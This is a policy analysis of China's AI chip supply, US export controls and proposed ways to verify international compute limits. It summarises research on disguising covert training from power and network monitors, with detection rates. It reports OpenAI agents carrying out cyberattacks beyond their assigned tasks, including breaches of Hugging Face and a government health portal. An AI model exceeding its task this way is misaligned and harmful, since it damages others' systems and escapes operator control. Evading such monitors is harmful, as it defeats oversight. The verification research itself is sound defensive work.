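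Other totals differ considerably. ChinaTalk's figures imply at least 6 million H100e in November 2026, since it says rented chips make up only about a fifth of the supply. In the spring, its analysts had counted chips and arrived at about 2.7 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a colleague then estimated how much compute Chinese AI companies needed for their work and got 2.8 million. The second analyst had seen the first result and admitted to a good deal of guessing, so the match gives only limited support to either estimate. China's supply has grown since the spring, but new methods probably also explain some of the increase in ChinaTalk's total.

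### Four measures of self-sufficiency

Claims about China's AI chip market appear to conflict. Hindustan Times cites an estimate by the bank UBS that domestic companies supplied 40 per cent of China's AI processors in 2025 and could supply nearly 90 per cent in 2028. It also cites the Chinese broker Everbright Securities, which puts Huawei's share of the market at a fifth in 2025. But according to ServerNews, Huawei claimed in February 2026 that its chips had overtaken Nvidia's in sales. Nvidia says American restrictions have effectively shut it out of China's data-centre market, yet Mint's *Nvidia processors power Chinese AI data centre projects worth $3 billion* describes new projects across China that specify its chips.

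These claims probably cover different periods and products. Huawei cannot have outsold Nvidia worldwide, since Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold more than five times as many chips in 2025. Huawei is also unlikely to have outsold Nvidia in China over the whole of 2025, since Everbright's figure shows that foreign companies still had most of the market. But Nvidia's legal sales of data-centre chips to China had collapsed by the end of that year, so Huawei could have been ahead in the most recent months. Nvidia's statement leaves out smuggled and rented chips, and more than 1 million gaming and workstation cards that Chinese companies bought in 2026. Some of the projects Mint describes may never get their planned chips.

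Even an accurate market share is a poor measure of the domestic share of new compute, because it excludes rented chips and may count a weak chip the same as a strong one. The Institute for Progress expects China's accessible compute to grow by 4.2 million H100e by the end of 2027, with 1.8 million coming from rentals. If all the remaining growth came from Chinese chips, the domestic share would be 57 per cent. If Washington stopped the new rentals, the share would rise to 100 per cent without any extra Chinese production. China would then look more self-sufficient but have less compute, as Southland did.

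Neither percentage shows whether the factories could keep working without foreign suppliers. Huawei's main chip in 2025 used logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Heim estimated in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that Huawei had obtained about 3 million dies from TSMC through a front company, enough to match 1 million H100s. SMIC now makes more of Huawei's dies, but it uses imported lithography machines. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* identifies lithography and memory as the hardest bottlenecks, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese companies to produce the most advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

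| Measure | Recent figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic companies' share of the Chinese market | 40% in 2025, perhaps nearly 90% in 2028 | Rented and smuggled chips |
| Domestic share of new compute | At most 57% in 2027 if rentals grow as forecast | How much compute there is in total |
| Output compared with the United States | Huawei at under 4% of Nvidia in 2026 | Other designers, and where the parts come from |
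| Independence in tools and memory | Chinese memory in about 57% of Huawei's 2026 compute; foreign lithography machines at SMIC | The quantity of chips |

The argument that China's chip industry will force a move to arms control usually relies on market share, the measure that is rising fastest. But its conclusion depends on China's output and independence from foreign suppliers, and China is much further behind on both.

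### Did the controls speed up Chinese production?

Critics say export controls gave Huawei a protected market. When Chinese companies could buy any Nvidia chip, they had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports, citing people familiar with the work, that DeepSeek is now training its next flagship, V5, on Ascend chips. Each attempt exposes faults that Huawei can fix, so losing access to Nvidia chips may well be improving Huawei's products.

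Memory is another likely example. Chinese chip designers depended on South Korean HBM until the United States restricted it in December 2024, and CXMT is now expanding production quickly. However, a worldwide shortage of HBM would have given CXMT a reason to enter the business anyway.

The argument against the critics is that China wanted its own chips long before the controls. Huawei released the first version of its AI software in 2018, four years before Washington imposed general restrictions on AI chips. Chan, a China specialist, told Congress in April 2026 that China was trying to localise nearly every part of the supply chain. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* argues that selling China older Nvidia chips would add to its compute and probably do little to slow this effort. Counterpoint Research likewise expected that renewed H200 sales would not weaken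 China's push for self-sufficiency.

The H200 case supports them. Washington approved large sales, but Hindustan Times reports that Beijing has in effect blocked the imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. Many of the H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong, so the approvals added less to China's supply than their number suggests. McGuire interpreted an earlier Chinese refusal to buy the weaker H20 as a bargaining tactic, which may partly explain the H200 block too. Either way, Beijing can protect Huawei's market without American help. But it would not need to block imports if Chinese companies already preferred domestic chips, so Huawei would probably have lost some orders if American sales had been unrestricted.

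Total supply of up to 3.5 million AI chips in 2026 falls well short of Chinese demand, which Tom's Hardware puts far above 5 million, so a lack of orders is not currently limiting Chinese output. Shutting out more Nvidia chips cannot make Huawei produce more this year if it lacks memory. It can raise prices and profits, and those profits pay for factories that open years later. The controls on memory and chipmaking tools directly reduce what those factories can make.

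Export controls on AI chips have probably increased demand for Chinese chips and sped up some domestic development, especially in software and memory. Controls on chipmaking tools and memory have almost certainly limited the number and quality of those chips. Huawei used TSMC's dies and South Korean memory when it could get them, which suggests that it would be making more compute today if it still had access to them. The controls may therefore have made China more independent while reducing how much compute it produces. Nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without the controls, and the balance between these effects could change once Chinese memory production catches up.

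### What would show that denial had stopped working

Prices are a better guide to China's self-sufficiency in AI chips than domestic market share, which would not show self-sufficiency even at 90 per cent, for the reasons already given. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China in October 2026. Buyers would not pay nearly five times the world price if they had a good substitute. If the premium disappeared while Chinese companies were still free to use Nvidia's chips, either smuggling would have become easy or domestic chips would have become good enough.

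Output is a slower test of whether denial is losing its effect. The evidence would be Huawei's production with Chinese memory rising well above 2 per cent of Nvidia's and continuing to rise for several years. An increase that came from smuggled HBM would instead show weak enforcement. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, a scenario Epoch considers implausible, its production would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. For tools, the evidence that denial was losing its effect would be a Chinese lithography machine in mass production, or a SMIC factory that maintained its output after foreign companies stopped supplying parts and service.

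AI developers' choice of chips may give an earlier sign of self-sufficiency. If DeepSeek trains V5 mainly on Ascend chips and the model competes with the best, domestic hardware can support at least one very large training run. The evidence would be stronger if several developers chose Ascend while they could still rent Nvidia chips. One successful model would not prove that China had enough chips to serve it to hundreds of millions of users.

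The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. It attributes this partly to distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is a problem for supporters of denial, because a wide gap in chips does little to keep dangerous capabilities out of China if the gap in models is that narrow.

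The November rule will test how closely the two gaps are connected. Lin reports that if Moonshot, a Chinese developer, lost all its overseas compute, the time between its major model releases could grow from six months to more than a year. ChinaTalk estimates that every 10 percentage points of rented compute the rule stops will set back China's supply of compute for advanced training by a little over a month by the end of 2028. If the rule stops most rentals and Chinese models stay six months behind anyway, denying compute will have done little to limit what they can do. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because American companies have also started blocking distillation.

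## Tests and designs for verifying compute limits

Outside estimates are good enough to show that Huawei is far behind Nvidia. An agreed ceiling on compute would need much better figures, because each government would have to know whether the other had exceeded it. No two governments have tried to verify such a ceiling. Researchers have tested some verification methods on single chips or in simulations, but most exist only as designs.

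*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed overview of designs for verifying rules on work that takes thousands of advanced chips several months. A verifier would have to confirm that declared work is what the operator claims and obeys the rules, and that nobody is doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. The paper proposes six layers of checks: security features inside chips, taps on network traffic, external sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The layers that rely on people could start fairly soon, but the technical ones will probably remain open to circumvention until engineers make substantial progress. Even very good monitoring of known data centres would achieve little if nobody could find the hidden ones, because a cheater would choose the weakest point.

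### What the draft agreements would limit

The strictest detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on catastrophic AI risks. Member countries would locate existing AI chips, gather them in monitored facilities, track new production and check what the chips were being used for. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips.

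*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes that the United States and China negotiate an agreement with other chipmaking countries and set up an international agency. Operators would report their computation to a national agency and to the international one. Later, the hardware would report its use to the operator and directly to the international agency.

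*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. The MIRI draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, while Aguirre's limit is 1,000 times higher, at 10²⁷. GPT-4's training run was 20 times over the MIRI limit, but under Aguirre's proposal it would have needed only a licence.

Both limits apply to training runs, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing. With a SALT-style ceiling on the number of chips, inspectors would only have to count them, but a country could put all its permitted chips into one enormous training run.

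### Declaring chips and confirming the count

An agreement would start with each side listing its chips and data centres. Belfield proposes a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique number, along with a chain of custody and random audits. The chip factory, the packaging plant and the data centre would each record the number, much as New START's parties tracked individual missiles.

No government has a registry of this kind. Koopmanschap and Barten use the closest public substitute, Epoch AI's data, to show how much an outsider can learn. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the data centres housing only 15 per cent of the total. A government could do better, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites, but it is still much harder to find out where a chip is than who bought it.

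China's first declaration would be especially hard to confirm because of smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at about 660,000 H100e through 2025. Their owners have reason not to report them, and Beijing may not know where they all are. An honest Chinese declaration could therefore be wrong by hundreds of thousands of H100e, and American inspectors would struggle to tell such an error from cheating.

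Inspectors could check a declared site by sampling. If 1 per cent of the chips are missing or do not match the registry, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. However, sampling at declared sites will not find chips that never entered the registry.

Between visits, the chips could help confirm their own location. A trusted server nearby sends a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds of the message being sent shows the chip is at most 200 kilometres from the server. The method fails if the owner can extract the key and put it in another device. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, describes location tracking as relatively straightforward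 but warns that current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent tampering.

### Checking what declared chips do

An operator's chips, or devices attached to them, could log which programs and data the chips used and sign the log so that nobody could change it later. An auditor would then rerun randomly chosen parts of the logged work on a separate cluster that both sides trusted and compare the results. Some chips already have the basic security features, but Baker and colleagues list many unsolved problems, including how to show that a chip's hardware matches its published design.

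Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to avoid relying on the chip. Their device would sit on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world. It would convert all traffic into hashes, short strings that change if anyone alters the data, and send only these to the verifier. The operator would keep the data and produce any part the verifier later asked for. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

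The device would also remove hidden messages from the timing and formatting of the traffic. Optical splitters would let the operator see everything the verifier received, so neither side would have to trust the other's processor. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months. The design would make it difficult to send a secretly trained model out of the data centre over the network, though it would not directly stop the training. Guards would still have to keep people from carrying the model out on a disk.

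Power measurement has the most experimental evidence. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training is recognisable mainly because the chip regularly pauses its heaviest arithmetic to update the model's parameters.

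The researchers then tried four ways to make training look like inference. They tested each disguise on a classifier that had seen only the other three. For three of the disguises, the classifier caught at least 99 per cent of the training. In the fourth, the operator made small updates to part of a model between long stretches of real inference, and detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent. Adding a test for the brief power dip during an update raised detection to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

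A cheater can always invent a disguise that a classifier has not seen. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore recorded the current pattern of the declared work and flagged everything else. On one H200 running a small model, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in nearly nine hours, though the chip was idle for most of that time.

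The monitor depends on reference recordings that contain no hidden training. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one hidden training run completely and raised no alarm on permitted work. Inspectors would have to supervise the reference recordings and then test the monitor with realistic hidden training. An alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, and that work could be training, a scientific simulation or a mistake.

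Putting a probe on every chip would be intrusive, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single power meter for a whole facility. In large-scale training, thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results, roughly once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls. The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the method caught at least 87 per cent of such runs over a full day. In small experiments, an operator using that disguise needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train a model equally well. No one has yet repeated the test at a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could set off the detector.

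A meter is much worse at measuring how much computation took place. Some operations use more energy than others, so an operator can do its declared work cheaply and spend the saved energy on something else. Leaving out energy for cooling and other overheads, the limit is:

most hidden work = declared work × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose an operator declares 100 units of work, each of which could plausibly use 1 to 1.3 units of energy. If each uses only 1, the operator has 30 units of energy to spare. That is enough for 50 units of hidden work at 0.6 each, if the machine has enough spare time. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports a worst case, based on measurements of Nvidia A100 chips, in which hidden work reaches 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can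 exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format. If the verifier can re-run the declared work under the same conditions and impose other restrictions, the limit falls to 5.9 per cent.

### Searching for undeclared sites

Satellites can search for data centres without the other side's permission. Large data centres have distinctive cooling equipment, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier that recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample. It missed every smaller site, but the sample included only four of them. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100e of Nvidia hardware. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

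Scher and Thiergart expect that analysts will seldom be able to tell AI data centres from other data centres in satellite images, and may mistake them for other industrial buildings. Electricity records could help, because data centres draw power steadily day and night. But utilities would have to share those records, and in China utilities are under state control.

People may know about sites that satellites miss. Suppose 200 people know about a secret data centre, and each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 63 per cent. If each person's chance is 0.1 per cent, the total falls to 18 per cent. Nobody knows the real figure for China, where reporting a state secret to foreigners can bring severe punishment. Whistleblower programmes are ready to use, but the assurance they would give is very hard to estimate.

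### Hiding 5 per cent of Huawei's chips

If China secretly kept 5 per cent of the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, it would have 44,000 H100e, or nearly 90,000 Ascend 950DT chips. Nvidia hardware of that capacity would draw about 44 megawatts. Huawei's chips would probably draw more power, because SMIC's older manufacturing process makes them less efficient.

An H100 is rated at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, the hidden cluster could do this much training in 90 days:

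44,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about seven times GPT-4's training run. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison also includes *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which sets a limit of 10²⁵ operations, and *A Narrow Path*, which sets 10²⁷. The time that the hidden cluster would need to reach each limit varies enormously:

| Draft agreement | Largest permitted training run (operations) | Time for the hidden cluster to reach it |
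|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ | 16 hours |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ | 1 week |
| *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 22 months |

Satellites would probably find the cluster if China put it in one ordinary data centre, but they might well miss it if China disguised the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out an adversary hiding sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. China could also split the cluster among five sites of about 9 megawatts each, just below the level at which the satellite classifier worked. Training one model across all five would need fast links between them and would probably be less efficient.

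Inspectors could not detect the missing chips from production estimates either, because the uncertainty in Epoch AI's figure for Huawei is much larger than 5 per cent. They would need the factories' own records.

China might not need a secret site to hide compute. If it declared the other 836,000 H100e and power measurement had the same limits as for A100s, an operator could hide work equivalent to as much as 49,000 H100e inside declared data centres. This figure assumes that the verifier re-runs declared work. Other checks, such as signed records, would have to close this gap.

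How much the cheating would matter depends on the agreement's purpose. The hidden cluster equals about 0.2 per cent of Nvidia's expected output in 2026, so it would barely change the balance between the two countries. Under the MIRI draft, it would be a very serious violation, because 90 days of training would use more than 100 times the permitted compute. The strictest agreements, which aim to prevent dangers from fairly small training runs, are therefore the hardest to verify. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is much easier to check but allows models far larger than GPT-4. Any fixed limit would also restrict capabilities less as algorithms improve.

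### Verification when China makes its own chips

As long as Chinese companies use Nvidia chips, the United States can require Nvidia to build in location checks or activity logs. It cannot require this of Huawei, so Beijing would have to order Huawei to add the features and then let foreigners examine the designs, the factories and the finished chips. Even that might not be enough, because a 2026 survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues concluded that no single technique can reliably show that a chip is free of hidden modifications by a highly capable state. China would have the same worry about American chips, especially if they sent reports to an agency in which Washington had influence.

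External power probes and network taps depend less on who made the chip, so they become more valuable as China becomes self-sufficient in chips. But they require access to Chinese data centres, and researchers would have to repeat the tests on Ascend chips, since all the published results come from Nvidia hardware or simulations.

Tracking new chips would also become more difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking can work because so few companies make advanced chips and memory, but a self-sufficient China would use factories under Beijing's control. Advanced chip factories are still too large and complex to build in secret, so inspectors would know where to go, but they would need permission to count the wafers going in and the chips coming out. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the central problem for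 a bilateral agreement.

AI Frontiers also published an argument that the two countries could verify a slowdown without futuristic technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to major AI companies. This would avoid much of the engineering, but it raises Coe and Vaynman's problem of an inspector who learns too much, because the auditors would see the companies' most valuable secrets.

### How chips differ from missiles

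| | Long-range missiles | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A silo is visible from space and takes months to dig | 100 H100e fit in a shipping container; only large data centres stand out |
| Mobility | Silos cannot move, though some missiles can | Lorries can move the chips, and distant users can rent them |
| Civilian use | Almost none | Most use is commercial, so a low ceiling affects the whole economy |
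| Speed of improvement | A missile type can stay in service for decades | New chips arrive almost every year, and software improves between them |
| What inspectors must see | The number of warheads, which the host can cover | What the chips are computing, which can change within seconds and may be a trade secret |

These differences make chips harder to verify than missiles in almost every respect. The main exception is that a dangerous training run needs many chips working together for weeks or months. A cheater has to power and cool them throughout, which gives the other side many chances to notice, whereas a hidden missile needs almost no electricity until launch.

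A compute ceiling would also need regular revision. If it counted chips, each side could replace old ones with faster ones, as the superpowers replaced single-warhead missiles with multiple-warhead ones under SALT I. Counting in H100 equivalents would avoid that problem, but better algorithms would still let each side do more with the same compute.

### The objection that China would cheat

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They say American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. Because China is behind, they add, it would benefit from anything that slowed the United States. They would rather deny China chips, tools, software and skilled people for as long as possible.

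They also claim that computing time, AI models, engineering talent and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". According to a note at the end, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this claim. The claim is too broad for computing time, since inspectors can count chips and the bench tests detected hidden work on them. It is more convincing for models, which anyone can copy.

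Their prediction about Chinese intentions may be right, but treaties do not have to assume good faith. By Paul Nitze's standard, verification only has to catch militarily significant cheating in time for a response. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 averages about 63,000 H100e a day, so the United States could match the hidden 44,000 with less than a day's production. A small violation should also usually bring only a small advantage because, as AI Frontiers observes, the value of AI rises gradually with performance rather than suddenly, as it does with a first nuclear weapon.

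This reply is weaker if a single training run could produce a system that gave its owner a lasting lead, a possibility that AI Frontiers mentions but treats as unproven. It also does not address a danger both countries share, because extra American chips would not undo the damage if a secret Chinese model escaped its developers' control.

Dodge and Hochberg's historical argument is harder to answer. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Versailles Treaty but lacked the will to enforce it. Better sensors would not have solved that problem, and the technical studies mostly address detection rather than enforcement. The United States could threaten to cut off chips or chipmaking tools if it caught China cheating, but that threat would weaken as China became self-sufficient.

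## What governments and analysts want compute policy to achieve

A threat to cut off chip sales to China can enforce an agreement only if Washington would otherwise allow them. American officials have said since 2022 that they want to stay ahead of China in AI, while Chinese leaders say they want the two countries to cooperate. Such statements are evidence of each government's aims but not of whether a policy will work, and officials also use them to bargain and to please audiences at home.

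### The American aim of staying ahead

Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, called in September 2022 for the largest possible lead in a few basic technologies, including advanced logic and memory chips. The first chip rule followed three weeks later.

The Trump administration kept this aim. In January 2025 the president ordered his officials to sustain and enhance American "global AI dominance", and that July his administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that keeping the lead over China was "of utmost importance", and that this lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’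 in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article posted by Senator Jim Banks's office.

The same administration also approved large sales of H200 chips to China. Sullivan wanted the gap as wide as possible, while Trump's officials have accepted a narrower one as long as the United States stays ahead. They also weigh the gap against good relations with Beijing. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports Trump's suggestion that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, the cloud company suspected of diverting chips, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, Washington delayed the restrictions without getting any limit on Chinese compute in return.

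### How a lead could buy time

One reason to want a lead is military. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think-tank, says China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Bessent argues that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

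The other reason is safety. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has argued that a developer with a rival close behind cannot take the time to be careful. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said that supporting export controls did not conflict with his concern about a race, because he worried about the two countries being evenly matched. Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026) reports that he said American companies could not slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace.

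By September, Amodei (2026) was nevertheless arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His two main reasons, according to the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, are that AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors and that in July OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

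Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He does not offer to relax the chip controls in return. He asks Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" and wants a crackdown on smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, although slower progress at the frontier would also restrict its own products. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes principles for AI legislation.

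The plan needs a lead long enough to spend. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not learn from American work. If China kept up its present pace while American companies took extra time, the lead would change as follows:

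| Starting American lead | After one extra year | After two extra years |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 months | China ahead by 5–6 months | China ahead by 17–18 months |
| 13–14 months | United States ahead by 1–2 months | China ahead by 10–11 months |

ChinaTalk argues that China would not keep up its present pace if American companies delayed their releases. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have already tested and buy similar training data more cheaply. If American companies kept building but held each new model back for six more months, Chinese companies would have about six months' less material to learn from, and the gap might barely change.

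Limits on American compute would reduce the lead more, but by less than it might seem, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before. The Institute for Progress's 16-to-1 ratio in training compute amounts to four doublings, and American companies would lose one of them if they gave up half their compute. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own companies without an agreement with China and still stay ahead. This conclusion depends on China remaining short of chips, so it would be undermined if Chinese chip output rose enough to close the gap in scale.

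### The case for reducing shared risks

Supporters of mutual risk reduction also think a narrow lead makes developers hasty, but they doubt that widening it is the best remedy. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gives a simple model of the problem. Teams race to build a powerful AI system, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. If every team knows how capable the others are, the leading team's precautions give this result:

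chance of avoiding disaster = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 100 per cent

The lead is measured against the advantage a team would get from abandoning all its precautions. Enmity runs from 0, for a team that would be just as happy if its rival won safely, to 1, for a team that considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The leader can take precautions without being overtaken only up to the point where the team behind would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and pull ahead.

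In the model, a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8 give a 25 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity raises that chance to 50 per cent. If export controls doubled both the American lead and the enmity, the danger would not change. Denial therefore reduces the danger only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. No one has measured either effect for chips, and the model assumes a race with a single winner, which real AI development may not have.

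Supporters also point out that accidents cross borders. VOA reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the American AI platform Hugging Face, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. An American lead in AI would not have protected the portal, because the agent came from an American company.

Another argument is that a country will not cooperate with a rival trying to contain it. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes the two governments' 2024 talks in Switzerland, where the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". But in November 2024, with two rounds of chip controls in force, the two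 governments agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Resentment of the controls may therefore be a bigger obstacle to talks about compute than to narrow promises that require little of either side.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing game, Intelligence Rising, held over four years. Participants play the leaders of governments and AI companies, and facilitators decide the results of their choices. The facilitators found that races were destabilising and that good outcomes usually needed international cooperation, though players' agreements often proved fragile. These findings are the impressions of people who ran the game and wrote its rules, and there was no comparison group, so they are better evidence of how informed people reason about a race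 than of how governments would behave.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang describe a way to restrain a rival without its consent. They argue that a state trying to dominate others through advanced AI should expect them to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Other states could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run, then escalate to physical attacks on data centres.

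Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this threat already exists, and want to make it more stable. Governments would tell each other what would provoke an attack, and companies would build data centres away from cities. The three also favour keeping AI chips from terrorists and rogue states, and making more chips in the United States. The deterrent would still work if China became self-sufficient in chips, because a saboteur can damage a data centre regardless of who made its chips.

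Critics have mostly questioned whether governments could carry out such a policy. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in 2025 that rivals would struggle to see how close a project was to success, especially if progress came from better algorithms rather than larger data centres. A government could then attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. David Abecassis of MIRI argued the same year that the threat of sabotage would deter only if both sides knew exactly what would trigger it, and that the trigger would have to come early enough for the sabotage to work.

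MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence because a government would have to attack first, based on an intelligence estimate, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. The United States and the Soviet Union both considered striking China's nuclear sites in the 1960s, but neither did. Beijing or Washington might reasonably doubt that the other would bomb a data centre to stop a training run.

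Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has since become more worried about whether humans can control AI than about which country wins the AI race. In an essay dated 22 November 2026, which VOA quotes, he writes that it is "hard to imagine" humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

### The 2026 talks

The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the Biden administration's talks on AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, this changed in spring 2026 because Washington and Beijing were alarmed by Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. At the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI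 governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that Beijing then confirmed the governments would hold a formal dialogue.

During Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the two sides agreed to a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents, according to China's foreign ministry (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

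Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for an incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need a threshold for telling each other. He suggested an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country as a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. A government can report an incident without revealing how much compute it has, so the channel is much easier to agree on than a compute ceiling. Washington and Moscow likewise set up their direct line nine years before they limited any missiles.

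In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned that "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

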